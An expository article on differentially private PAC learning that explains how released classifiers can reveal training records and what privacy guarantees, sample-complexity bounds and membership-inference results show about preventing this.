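# Differentially private PAC learning: how a released classifier can reveal its training data, and when this can be prevented

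## What PAC learning and differential privacy each require

Differentially private PAC learning is a branch of learning theory that studies which rules an algorithm can learn from people's records while meeting two requirements. The learned rule has to predict well on new cases, and the published result may depend only slightly on any one person's record. Leslie Valiant proposed the first requirement, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. The second, differential privacy, dates from 2006. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) combined them and asked which learning problems remain solvable.

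Suppose a clinic has the records of 10,000 patients. Each record gives a patient's sex, age and blood pressure, and whether the patient has had a heart attack. The clinic runs a learning algorithm on the records to obtain a classifier that predicts heart attacks from the other three entries. It publishes the classifier for other clinics to use, but keeps the records private. Other clinics will want to know how often the classifier errs on their own patients. The 10,000 patients are worried about what a stranger could work out about one of them by studying the classifier.

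### The PAC model

An input x is what the classifier receives, here a patient's sex, age and blood pressure. An example is an input with its label y, which is 0 or 1. A hypothesis, or classifier, is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible input. The training sample S is the list of n examples that the learner receives, one per person.

The model assumes that the inputs come independently from a single distribution P, unknown to the learner, and that future patients come from the same P. It also assumes that some unknown function c produces all the labels, and that c belongs to a known set of functions, the concept class C. The class stands for whatever the learner's designer knows or guesses beforehand about the form of the rule. Sivakumar (2023), in *A Basic Overview of Private PAC learning*, gives the case of a tumour detector for CT scans, where C might contain every function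 that a neural network of a certain depth can compute. The error of a hypothesis h is its chance of mislabelling a fresh input:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from P.

An algorithm is a PAC learner for C, with error α and failure probability β, if for every distribution P and every c in C it turns n random examples into a hypothesis h with

Pr[err(h) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − β.

The probability is over both the draw of the examples and the algorithm's own random choices. In the name, "approximately" refers to α and "probably" to β. Every learner needs β because an unlucky draw may consist of nearly identical patients and provide almost no information. The definition requires the guarantee to hold for every distribution because nobody knows the true distribution of a clinic's patients.

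In the realizable case, some c in C labels every example correctly. Real records often violate this assumption. For example, two patients with the same sex, age and blood pressure may have different histories, and then no function of those three entries fits both. The agnostic setting drops the assumption. P then generates inputs and labels together, and the learner must achieve err(h) ≤ OPT + α, where OPT is the smallest error of any function in C. Most theorems on private learning concern the realizable case. Known reductions extend them to the agnostic case but require more examples.

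The sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs for given α and β. For a private learner, it also depends on the privacy parameters. A proper learner outputs only functions from C, while an improper one may output any function. This choice makes little difference to the sample complexity without privacy, but it can make a large difference with it.

### Two running examples

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to T, such as blood pressure measured in small steps. The threshold function with cut-off t labels every input up to and including t as 0 and every larger input as 1. The class of threshold functions has T members, one for each t from 1 to T. The point function at a labels the input a as 1 and every other input as 0, like a test for one genetic variant among T. There are also T point functions.

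Thresholds are easy to learn without privacy. The learner returns any threshold function that fits the sample. It can err only on inputs between its own cut-off and the true one, where no example fell. Take two stretches of inputs, one directly below the true cut-off and one directly above, each with probability α. If each stretch contains an example, the error is at most α. All n examples miss a given stretch with probability at most (1 − α)^n, which is at most e^(−αn), so n = ln(2/β)/α examples are enough for a failure probability of at most β. An error of 10 percent and a failure probability of 5 percent require 37 patients. For α = β = 1/4, the bound gives 9, in line with the "roughly 10" that Sivakumar gives. The bound does not depend on T, and the argument also works for cut-offs anywhere on the real line.

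### VC dimension

Thresholds and other easily learned classes all have a small VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling the inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Threshold functions shatter the single input 2, since the cut-off t = 1 gives it label 1 and t = 2 gives it label 0. They shatter no pair, because if a is smaller than b, no threshold function gives label 1 to a and label 0 to b. So v = 1. Point functions shatter any single input but no pair, because no point function gives label 1 to two inputs, so v = 1 for them too.

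At fixed accuracy and confidence, an ordinary PAC learner needs on the order of v examples. Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) start from this classical fact in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. With the dependence on accuracy and confidence included, a constant times (v ln(e/α) + ln(1/β))/α examples suffice. If v is infinite, no number of examples is enough.

### Littlestone dimension

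Private learning depends heavily on another number, the Littlestone dimension d, which is defined by a game. In each round, an adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then announces the true label. The adversary may choose labels as the game goes along, provided that at least one function in the class agrees with all the labels announced so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner.

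For thresholds, the adversary uses binary search. Let T = 8, so that the cut-off may be any whole number from 1 to 8. The adversary names the input 5. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary announces 1, which leaves the cut-offs 1 to 4; if the learner predicts 1, the adversary announces 0, which leaves 5 to 8. Suppose 1 to 4 remain. The adversary names 3 and again announces the opposite of the prediction, which leaves two cut-offs. A third input separates those two in the same way. The learner has now made three mistakes in three rounds, and a threshold function still fits every announced label. Each round halves the candidates, so over T points the adversary forces ⌊log₂ T⌋ mistakes. For a million points that is 19, while the VC dimension is still 1. If the cut-off can be any real number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep halving the candidates forever, so d is infinite.

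The adversary's plan can be drawn as a tree in which each branching point carries an input and the two edges below it carry the labels 0 and 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some function in the class gives the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension equals the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. It is at least this depth because the adversary can walk down the tree, always taking the edge that contradicts the prediction, and so force a mistake at every level.

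For the other direction, the learner needs a strategy that makes at most d mistakes. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) describes the standard one, which goes back to Littlestone. Given an input x, the learner splits the functions consistent with the labels seen so far by whether they label x 0 or 1, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the whole set, because joining their trees under x would then give a tree one level deeper than the maximum. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. After d mistakes the dimension is zero, so the remaining functions agree on every input and the learner makes no more mistakes.

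Point functions, by contrast, have d = 1 however many inputs there are, because a learner that predicts 0 until it first sees the label 1 makes only one mistake, after which it knows the function. In general, v ≤ d ≤ log|C|, where |C| is the number of functions in the class. The first inequality holds because a shattered set of v inputs gives a shattered tree of depth v when every path uses those inputs in the same order. The second holds because a tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each path requires a different function.

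Some other classes also contain thresholds. In *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, Alon, Livni and colleagues (2019) say that a class contains k thresholds if it has k functions that behave like threshold functions on some k inputs. Every such class has Littlestone dimension at least log k, rounded down, by the same binary search.

### Differential privacy

Two training samples are neighbouring if they have the same length and differ in one example. (Some authors, Moran and Yan among them, add or delete an example instead of replacing one. Passing from their convention to this one changes the sample complexity only by a constant factor.) A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for all neighbouring samples S and S′ and every event E about the output,

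Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

A learning algorithm outputs a hypothesis, and E can be any statement about that hypothesis, such as "the classifier gives label 1 to a 50-year-old woman with this blood pressure." The inequality also holds with S and S′ exchanged. The guarantee is called pure privacy when δ = 0 and approximate privacy when δ is small and positive.

An old survey technique illustrates the definition. To estimate how common an embarrassing trait is, an interviewer has each respondent toss a coin in secret. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Someone with the trait says yes with probability 3/4, and someone without it says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the answer is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. A single yes doesn't prove that the respondent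 has the trait, but the average of many answers still gives a good estimate of how common it is.

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of an outcome. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is 1.105, so an outcome that had probability 1 percent without a patient's true record has at most 1.1 percent with it. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 percent. At ε = 15 the factor exceeds three million, and the inequality restricts very little. Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that, under pure privacy, taking part changes a person's expected utility by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever that person values.

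The δ needs more care because it allows rare events in which the e^ε bound fails. An algorithm that picks one of the n records at random and prints it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, since replacing one record changes the result only if that record is picked, which has probability 1/n. Yet this algorithm exposes one patient every time it runs. For this reason Dwork and Roth call values of δ near 1/n very dangerous and ask for a δ smaller than the inverse of any polynomial in n. Alon and colleagues describe the usual choice as a small constant for ε, say 0.1, and a negligible δ, which can be thought of as a tiny chance of a catastrophic leak, perhaps of all the data.

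The proofs often use two consequences of the definition. The first is post-processing: no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. If someone applies a function f to the published classifier, then f(A(S)) lies in a set E exactly when A(S) is one of the outputs that f maps into E, and the definition's inequality already covers that event. The clinic therefore does not need to predict what strangers will do with the classifier, which other registers they will compare it with, or how much computing power they have.

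The other is group privacy. If two samples differ in k examples, changing one example at a time turns the first into the second. Under pure privacy, each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so the probabilities for the two samples differ by at most a factor of e^(kε). For a family of four at ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.49. The same bound applies to one patient who appears in the sample four times, so a guarantee per record is weaker than a guarantee per person unless each person supplies only one record. Under approximate privacy, the additive term also grows, to at most k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. The protection has to weaken for large groups because a sample made up entirely of different people should be able to produce a different classifier.

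### The informed adversary

To see how much an adversary can gain from the published classifier, suppose they already have 9,999 of the clinic's 10,000 records and know that the last one is either z₀ or z₁, each with probability 1/2. They might know the patient's sex, age and blood pressure, but not whether the patient had a heart attack. The adversary examines the classifier and guesses which record is the real one.

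Let a be the probability of guessing z₁ when z₁ is the truth, and b the probability of guessing z₀ when z₀ is the truth. The overall chance of being right is (a + b)/2. The two possible samples are neighbouring, and by post-processing the guess is as private as the classifier. Under pure privacy this gives

a ≤ e^ε(1 − b) and b ≤ e^ε(1 − a).

Adding the two inequalities and solving for a + b shows that the adversary is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is 0.525 at ε = 0.1 and 0.731 at ε = 1, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. With a positive δ the bound becomes (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which is almost the same when δ is tiny. The bound cannot be improved in general, because the survey technique reaches it. At ε = ln 3 the bound is 3/4, and an adversary who takes each respondent's answer as true is right with exactly that probability.

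If the last record is equally likely to have any of 100 values, then by the same reasoning, pure privacy limits the chance of guessing the right one to e^ε/(99 + e^ε). At ε = 1 that is 2.7 percent, compared with 1 percent for a random guess.

A deterministic algorithm cannot protect its data against this adversary unless it ignores the data. Dwork and Roth's argument starts with two samples on which the algorithm's outputs differ and turns one into the other one record at a time. The output must change at some step, and an adversary trying to distinguish the samples before and after that step learns the changed record with certainty. A private learner must therefore be randomized, and ordinary learners, which return a function that fits the sample best, are not differentially private.

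### Both requirements at once

A private PAC learner is an algorithm that satisfies both definitions. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues stated the privacy requirement with δ = 0, and later work also allows a positive δ. Each definition is easy to satisfy alone. An algorithm that always outputs the same classifier is perfectly private, though it learns nothing from the data. The threshold rule given earlier is accurate with 37 patients but provides no privacy.

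The accuracy and privacy conditions apply to different data. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call them "qualitatively different requirements". The learner has to be accurate only on random examples, which in the realizable case some function in C labels correctly, and even then it may fail with probability β. Privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring samples, including samples that no distribution in the model would produce. *Differentially Private PAC Learning* (2020), a survey on differentialprivacy.org, uses a changed label to show that privacy requires stability even when the new example contradicts the others.

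For example, suppose a learner returns a threshold function that fits its sample, in which everyone with a blood pressure above 140 has label 1 and everyone else has label 0. Now suppose one patient is replaced by another with a pressure of 180 and label 0. If any remaining patient with label 1 has a pressure below 180, no threshold function fits the new sample, so the learner has nothing to return. The designer of a private learner has to specify what it outputs on such a sample, and that output must have nearly the same distribution as before the change.

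Differential privacy protects even data that the PAC model rules out, because an adversary may have outside knowledge about the patients. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out that, given such knowledge, the distribution of the records can look very different from P, so a guarantee that relied on P would fail against a well-informed attacker. A low error rate on fresh test patients is therefore no evidence of privacy, because such a test samples only typical cases.

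The protection covers the whole example. In the clinic's case, this includes a patient's sex, age and blood pressure as well as whether they had a heart attack, because neighbouring samples may differ in all four entries of one patient's record.

Differential privacy does not protect facts about a person that follow from facts about the population. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms Mary, but it would have been the same without her record, so differential privacy does not count it as a breach. A stricter standard, under which nobody may learn anything about Mary from the study, would rule out every useful study. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises this objection to older methods that compare an attacker's beliefs before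 and after a release, because they treat general knowledge as a violation of privacy.

The exception is large for a classifier, because a classifier is released to make predictions. A stranger who knows a man's age and blood pressure can enter them into the clinic's classifier and get a guess about his heart. If the learner succeeded, such guesses are wrong for at most a fraction α of the population, and they are about as accurate for men who have never been to the clinic as for the patients whose records the learner used.

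## How a released classifier gives away a training example

Such guesses use only what the classifier reveals about the whole population. Many standard learners reveal more, because the function they return contains a patient's record.

Suppose a clinic studies scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C. One patient, Ruth, has the record (83, 1), where 83 is the vitamin C level in her blood, on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to T, and the label 1 means that she has scurvy. A point function gives label 1 to a single input and 0 to every other. Point functions are a poor model of scurvy, but they show the leak in its simplest form. *Private Learning* (Nissim, 2017) gives a learner for them. If some example has label 1, the learner returns the point function at that input; otherwise it returns the function that labels everything 0. Its error can exceed α only if the true point has probability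 above α and none of the n examples hit it, which happens with probability at most (1 − α)^n. So ln(1/β)/α examples are enough to keep the probability of failure to at most β. For an error of 10 percent and a failure probability of 5 percent, that is 30 patients. If Ruth's record is in the sample, the learner publishes a function that gives label 1 only to the level 83, and anyone who sees it knows that the sample contained the example (83, 1).

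### Cutting at the largest positive

Thresholds fit scurvy better, since low vitamin C levels cause the disease. In this section, a threshold function therefore assigns label 1 to levels up to its cut-off and 0 to higher levels, the reverse of the earlier labelling. In Nissim's example, patients with levels 2, 24, 57 and 83 have scurvy, and those with levels 121, 153, 176 and 182 do not. A natural learner returns the largest level labelled 1 as its cut-off. Here it returns 83, which is Ruth's exact level.

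This rule is a good PAC learner. Its cut-off is never above the true one, so we only have to apply the earlier argument for thresholds to the stretch of levels below the true cut-off. This means 30 patients are enough, instead of 37.

Now replace Ruth by a patient who has scurvy at level 60. The rule returns 60. The event "the cut-off is 83" has probability 1 on the first sample and probability 0 on its neighbour, so the definition of differential privacy requires

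1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

This forces δ = 1, whatever the value of ε. Every algorithm satisfies the definition with δ = 1, including one that prints the whole sample.

The cut-off also reveals that none of the other patients in the sample had scurvy at a level above 83. Suppose a neighbour knows that Karl took part and that his level is 121. The classifier predicts that he is healthy. That prediction could be wrong for a stranger with the same level, since the true cut-off may be higher than the published one. But it must be right for Karl, because if he had scurvy, the published cut-off would be at least 121. The classifier therefore reveals more about participants than about other people, which differential privacy forbids.

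Hiding the formula behind a web form would not help, because someone who can only submit levels and read the labels can find the cut-off by binary search, in 20 queries if T is a million. Simple statistics have the same weakness. Bun, Nissim and colleagues use the median vitamin C level as their example in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions*. With an odd number of patients, the median is always one patient's exact value.

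### From a number to a person

People can often use other data to attach a name to a record, even if the clinic removed all names and 83 is only a number. Dwork and Roth describe how a researcher found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" hospital data with the public voter register. His postal code, date of birth and sex were enough to identify him. Others identified Netflix subscribers by comparing the company's nameless film ratings with reviews on a public website. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) call the fields left after names are removed "signatures".

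A finely measured level can also identify a person. If the laboratory reports 83.417 instead of 83, probably nobody else in town has that value. Someone who finds it next to Ruth's name in another laboratory's file, and again in the published classifier, learns that she was in the scurvy study. Conversely, a colleague who knows that Ruth took part and had the highest level of all the patients with scurvy can read that level off the classifier.

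The largest-positive rule publishes only one patient's value, but that patient is always an outlier, the one with the highest vitamin C level among those with scurvy. Dwork and Roth treat accepting a method because it harms "just a few" people as a legitimate social judgement, but they add that outliers may be the people who need privacy most.

### Classifiers that contain their data

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new patient the label of the most similar patient in the sample. Software that applies the rule has to store the sample, so a clinic that releases the software also releases its records. Even if the clinic publishes only the resulting function, an adversary may be able to work out a patient's level. In the scurvy example, the label changes at 102, halfway between 83 and 121. An adversary who knows that the lowest level among the healthy patients is 121 can compute the other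 patient's level as 2 · 102 − 121 = 83.

A support vector machine keeps fewer records. Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, give its output as a weighted sum over the training examples. With labels −1 and 1 and with w for the weights, it is

f(x) = w₁y₁k(x, x₁) + … + wₙyₙk(x, xₙ).

The kernel k measures the similarity of two inputs, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. Training examples with nonzero weight are called support vectors, and evaluating f requires all of them in full. In the scurvy sample, a machine that separates the two groups by the widest possible gap has support vectors 83 and 121. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the kernel form "inherently non-private".

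The ICO, the UK's data protection authority, tells organisations in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* that supplying a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour model built on personal data is a transfer of personal data. In *Debunking data protection myths about AI*, it says that some AI models do store personal data, contrary to some developers' claims that none do.

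With a linear kernel, the clinic can add up the terms and publish only the total, so that no single record appears in the file. This keeps a casual reader from seeing a record, but the informed adversary can subtract the known terms. For example, suppose a classifier puts its cut-off at 99.75, halfway between the average level of the patients with scurvy, 41.5, and the average level of the healthy ones, 158. The adversary knows every record except (57, 1). If the missing patient has scurvy, the average for that group must be 2 · 99.75 − 158 = 41.5 and its sum 166. The three known levels add up to 109, which leaves 57. If the missing patient were healthy, the same calculation would give 183.83, which is not a whole number, so the adversary learns both the level and the label. The largest-positive rule protects this patient better, since its output stays at 83 when any other level below 83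 replaces 57.

An adversary can recover a training record by trial and error, without a formula to invert. Rubinstein and colleagues describe an adversary who knows the learner and all records but the last, and who runs the learner with different guesses for the missing record. If the learner is deterministic, any guess that fails to reproduce the published classifier is wrong. Sometimes the adversary does not need the other records. Dwork and Roth describe a differencing attack that uses two harmless-looking counts, the number of people in a database who have the sickle cell trait and the number of people not named X who have it. Subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait. A clinic that publishes a retrained classifier whenever a patient joins allows the same kind of attack, because successive classifiers differ by one patient's record. If the cut-off is 57 on Monday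 and 83 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that Ruth joined in between has her record.

This leakage is closely connected with what makes learners accurate. A sample compression scheme is a learner whose output depends only on a small part of the sample. Examples include the largest-positive rule, which needs a single example, and the support vector machine. Compression favours accuracy because a hypothesis that comes from one example and also fits the other seven has in effect been tested on those seven. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) traces the general theory. Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1986 that every sample compression scheme is a PAC learner, and Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every class of finite VC dimension has one. Every class that can be learned without privacy therefore has an accurate learner whose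 output anyone can rebuild from a few people's records. Whether a reader can also recover those records from the output depends on the scheme, and with the largest-positive rule it is trivial.

### Every deterministic learner leaks somewhere

The earlier argument against deterministic algorithms covers all these cases. If a deterministic learner L returns different hypotheses on two samples, and we turn one sample into the other by replacing one record at a time, at least one replacement changes L's output. The new output has probability 1 after that replacement and 0 before it, so δ must again be 1.

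It remains to show that an accurate learner returns different hypotheses on some pair of samples. Suppose the class contains functions c and c′ that disagree on an input x, with c(x) = 0 and c′(x) = 1, and consider a population in which everyone has the input x. The sample is then n copies of (x, 0) if c is the true function, and n copies of (x, 1) if c′ is. Since the true function determines the sample, a deterministic learner with β < 1 must succeed in both cases. With α < 1, success means labelling x correctly, so the two hypotheses differ at x and L is not private. The only exception is a class with a single function, where the learner can ignore the data.

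The chain from the first sample to the second passes through samples in which x appears with both labels, which never happens in the realizable case, but another chain avoids such samples. Let x₀ be an input on which c and c′ agree, such as level 1 for any two threshold functions on our scale. We first replace the copies of (x, 0) one at a time with copies of x₀ that have the common label, and then replace those one at a time with copies of (x, 1). The function c fits every sample in the first stage, and c′ fits every sample in the second. The output must still change at some step.

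A private learner therefore needs randomness, but choosing at random among all the functions that fit the sample does not make it private. If the patient at 57 in the scurvy sample is replaced by one with level 100, some threshold function fits the new sample whether or not the new patient has scurvy. Every classifier that fits gives the level 100 label 1 if this patient has scurvy and label 0 otherwise. The two possible samples are neighbouring, and a single query at 100 tells them apart with certainty. The same argument applies to any learner, proper or improper, that always fits its sample, however it uses randomness, so a private learner must sometimes mislabel an example in its own sample.

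### Rounding and noise

If the clinic publishes a rounded cut-off, such as 80 instead of 83, the rule is still deterministic, so the proof still applies. With rounding to the nearest ten, replacing a patient at 84 with one at 86 can move the published cut-off from 80 to 90.

Rounding the cut-off can also make the classifier much less accurate. Suppose half the population has level 83 and scurvy, while the other half has level 84 and is healthy. Only the cut-off 83 separates them, and rounding it to either 80 or 90 mislabels half the population. A finer grid helps with this population but not with one whose levels are even closer together, and a PAC learner has to work for every distribution.

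The proof does not apply when random noise is added to the cut-off. The usual choice is Laplace noise, whose density falls by a factor of e for every step of length b away from zero. With b = 5, an output near 83 is about 100 times (e^(23/5)) as likely when the largest positive is 83 as when it is 60. That corresponds to an ε of at least 4.6, which is weak protection. To guarantee ε = 1, b must be as large as the greatest distance that one record can move the cut-off. If all the other patients with scurvy have level 1, replacing the last one can move the cut-off from T to 1, so b must be T − 1. For T = 200 and the population at levels 83 and 84, the noisy cut-off then has about a 0.25 percent chance of rounding to the right value. Adding patients does not improve this chance, because b does not depend on n.

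Noise is much more useful when the learner limits the influence of each record. Rubinstein and colleagues replace the kernel with a fixed number F of random features, so the classifier consists of F coefficients and contains no support vectors. With the loss, the features and the penalty on a standard scale, they show that replacing one example changes the coefficients by at most 4√F/n in total. For 100 features and 10,000 patients, this bound is 0.004, and Laplace noise with b = 0.04 on each coefficient gives ε = 0.1. In experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, adding noise to the function that the learner minimizes generally gave better classifiers than adding it to the result.

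These methods do not solve the problem for thresholds. The penalty that limits each record's influence also limits how sharply the classifier's score can change between nearby inputs, so tightly packed data remain difficult. Rubinstein and colleagues also prove that a mechanism cannot be strongly private if its output stays too close to that of the ordinary support vector machine.

### Training on a random subset

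Suppose the clinic keeps each record with probability p, discards the others and applies the largest-positive rule to what is left. If it keeps Ruth's record, it publishes 83. The probability that the cut-off is 83 is therefore p if her record is in the original data and 0 if it is not, so δ is at least p. Keeping 30 of 10,000 patients on average requires p = 0.003, which is 30 times 1/n, a value of δ that Dwork and Roth already consider very dangerous. A larger clinic could reduce Ruth's risk by choosing a smaller p, but whenever the subset contains anyone with scurvy, the published cut-off is still some patient's exact level.

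Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call subsampling very intuitive but "not private in general", and they show that it can be made private for one class of functions. The inputs are strings of bits, and each function returns whether the sum of certain bits is even or odd. The learner has to find the positions of those bits, and every example gives a linear equation for them. A new equation removes at most half of the remaining solutions, unless it contradicts the earlier ones and removes them all. The private learner deliberately gives no answer half of the time. Otherwise it keeps each example with probability ε/4 and returns a random solution of the equations it has kept, if there is one. Keeping one more example can at most double the probability of returning any particular solution. A contradictory example can make the learner fail, but because the learner already fails at least half of the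 time, adding such an example raises the probability of failure by a factor of at most 1 + ε/4.

Thresholds lack this structure. The cut-offs that fit the scurvy sample are the 38 numbers from 83 to 120. If a healthy patient with level 84 joins, only 83 still fits, so the probability of picking 83 at random from the cut-offs that fit rises from 1/38 to 1. On a longer scale, it can rise from 1/T to 1.

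### Good results on new patients

A classifier that does not overfit, meaning that it does as well on new patients as on those it was trained on, can still reveal a training patient's data. The largest-positive rule reaches an error of 10 percent with 30 patients, yet it publishes one of their levels whenever any of them has scurvy. The ICO's guidance says that avoiding overfitting reduces the risk of privacy attacks but does not eliminate it, and the next section describes attacks on trained models.

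Error is an average over the population, so if 1 percent of people have levels from 61 to 83, the classifiers with cut-offs 60 and 83 differ in error by at most one percentage point. Testing them on new patients would hardly reveal a difference, but anyone who reads the cut-off can tell which classifier it is immediately. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues make this distinction in general terms. Learning theorists had long studied learners whose error changes little when one example changes. Differential privacy is stricter because it requires that the distribution of the entire output change only a little.

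A learner that does not overfit may still have no privacy, but privacy does prevent bad overfitting. According to Nissim, if a private learner has error α on its own sample, its error on the population is at most α + ε once the sample size n is at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε².

### How many bits a threshold learner must leak

The proofs so far rely on specially chosen samples, and a clinic might hope that random samples are safer. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, test this hope with a measure that averages over random samples. The mutual information I(S; L(S)) is the average number of bits by which the output L(S) reduces the uncertainty about the sample S. They prove that for every proper threshold learner that always fits its sample, randomized or not, there is a distribution in the realizable case with

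I(S; L(S)) = Ω(log log T / n²).

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times", and the logarithms have base 2.

The proof for a deterministic learner uses a table. Let T = 2^k. For each pair i < j, the learner receives a sample of n − 2 copies of level 1 with label 1, one example at i with label 1, and one at j with label 0. The cut-off it returns goes in row i, column j and in row j, column i. The diagonal cell of row i contains i. Because the learner is proper and fits its sample, every entry lies between its row number and its column number.

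Some row of such a table contains at least k + 1 different values, as does the matching column. For k = 1 this is easy to check. For larger k, we divide the table into quarters. The top left quarter contains only values from the lower half of the scale, and by induction one of its rows has k different values. The bottom right quarter contains only values from the upper half, and one of its columns has k different values. If the value in the cell where this row and column meet is in the lower half, it is new to the column, and if it is in the upper half, it is new to the row. In either case, the row or column that gains the new value has at least k + 1 different values.

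We use this row, row r, to build the distribution. If it has at least k/2 different cut-offs to the right of the diagonal (a similar construction works if they are on the other side), we take r as the true cut-off. We put most of the probability on level 1, put about 1/(2n) on level r, and spread another 1/(2n) evenly over the columns where these different cut-offs appear. With a probability of order 1/n², the sample looks exactly like one of those in the table. The published cut-off then identifies which of k/2 possible levels the last patient had. That is log(k/2) bits of information, where log k = log log T.

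Nachum and colleagues removed the factor 1/n² from the bound by observing that a learner never leaks more if it shuffles its examples first. After shuffling, the two informative examples can be anywhere in the sample, which makes the useful event far more likely and raises the bound to Ω(log log T) for every n ≥ 2. They also combined v separate threshold problems into a class of VC dimension v and proved a bound of Ω(v log log(T/v)) for it.

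The bound is tight up to a constant factor. Bassily and colleagues show that choosing a random threshold function among those that fit the training data leaks at most log log T bits plus a constant. A deterministic rule can do about as well by choosing, among the cut-offs that fit, the one divisible by the highest power of 2. For any true cut-off, this rule has at most about log T possible outputs, so identifying one takes about log log T bits.

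These numbers are small in practice, since log log T is about 4.3 for a million levels and 6 for 64-bit numbers. The theorem adds to the earlier proofs by showing that the leak occurs on average, under a distribution that the PAC model allows, and that it grows without limit as the scale becomes finer. However, the harmful distribution depends on the learner, and if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs in advance, O(v log n) bits are enough for any class of VC dimension v. The theorem also does not cover learners that are improper or that may misfit their sample. A later section proves that even these learners cannot be both accurate and private on very large domains.

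### Why counting bits is not a test of privacy

A learner can leak few bits about its sample and still not be private. Bassily and colleagues prove that a learner that picks a random point function among those that fit the sample leaks at most 2 bits if n is at most T/2. Yet if Ruth's record (83, 1) is in the sample, this learner publishes the point function at 83 every time. The number of bits is low because mutual information measures what the output adds for someone who already knows the distribution and the true function. Such a person expects 83 and learns little from it, whereas an adversary who lacks this knowledge learns that the sample contains a patient with scurvy at level 83. In the same paper, Bassily and colleagues show that this learner needs on the order of ln(1/β)/α examples, however large T is, while a proper learner with pure privacy needs a number that grows with log T.

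Even a small amount of mutual information can be harmful, because a single bit can reveal a diagnosis. Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even when an algorithm occasionally reveals a whole record. For example, an algorithm that prints one patient's 20-bit record with probability 1/1000 and otherwise prints nothing leaks about 0.02 bits of that record on average.

Conversely, a private algorithm can leak many bits in total. In the coin-toss survey, where ε = ln 3, each answer carries about 0.19 bits about the respondent if half the population has the trait. Ten thousand answers carry nearly 1,900 bits, far more than the 4 or so that are enough for a threshold learner on a scale of a million levels. But these bits are spread evenly over the respondents, and nobody can guess any one respondent's trait with more than 75 percent accuracy.

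By group privacy, pure privacy limits the total information the output can carry about the training data to at most about 1.44ε bits per record. Approximate privacy gives no such guarantee in general, as Bassily and colleagues note, citing work by De. If the records are independent, a weaker bound holds, but it depends on the size of the domain.

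## What attacks recover from trained models

The learners in the previous section are simple enough that we can work out by hand what they reveal. Most image classifiers, however, are neural networks, which compute a label from thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts all the weights slightly for each example, so no single weight is anyone's record. Researchers have used attacks to test whether a published network contains more than general patterns. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training sample. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to rebuild a record they have never seen.

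Membership inference determines only whether a person's record was in the training sample, but that fact alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trains a classifier only on patients with scurvy, to predict how severe the disease will become, anyone who finds out that Ruth's record was in the sample learns her diagnosis.

### Membership inference

The standard benchmark is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which exploits the fact that networks tend to be more confident about their training examples than about other examples. To test whether a record was in the training data, the attacker trains imitations of the released network on similar data, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then checks which group is closer to the released network in its confidence about that record.

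In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) allowed the attacker 256 imitations. They measured the share of training examples the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of other examples. Random guessing would identify 0.1 percent of the training examples at that error rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the attack identified 10.3 percent of a conventionally trained network's training examples. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it identified 15.8 percent.

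Differential privacy limits the share of training examples an attack can identify at a given false positive rate. At ε = 1 and with a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of examples outside the training set can identify at most about 0.27 percent of the training examples.

Ordinary measures against overfitting also weaken the attack. When Jebreel and colleagues used more varied training images and stronger regularization, the CIFAR-10 figure fell from 10.3 to 2.7 percent. It fell to 0.5 percent when they also started from a network pretrained on another large set of photographs. The same changes raised accuracy on new images from 93.6 to 94.1 and then to 97.0 percent.

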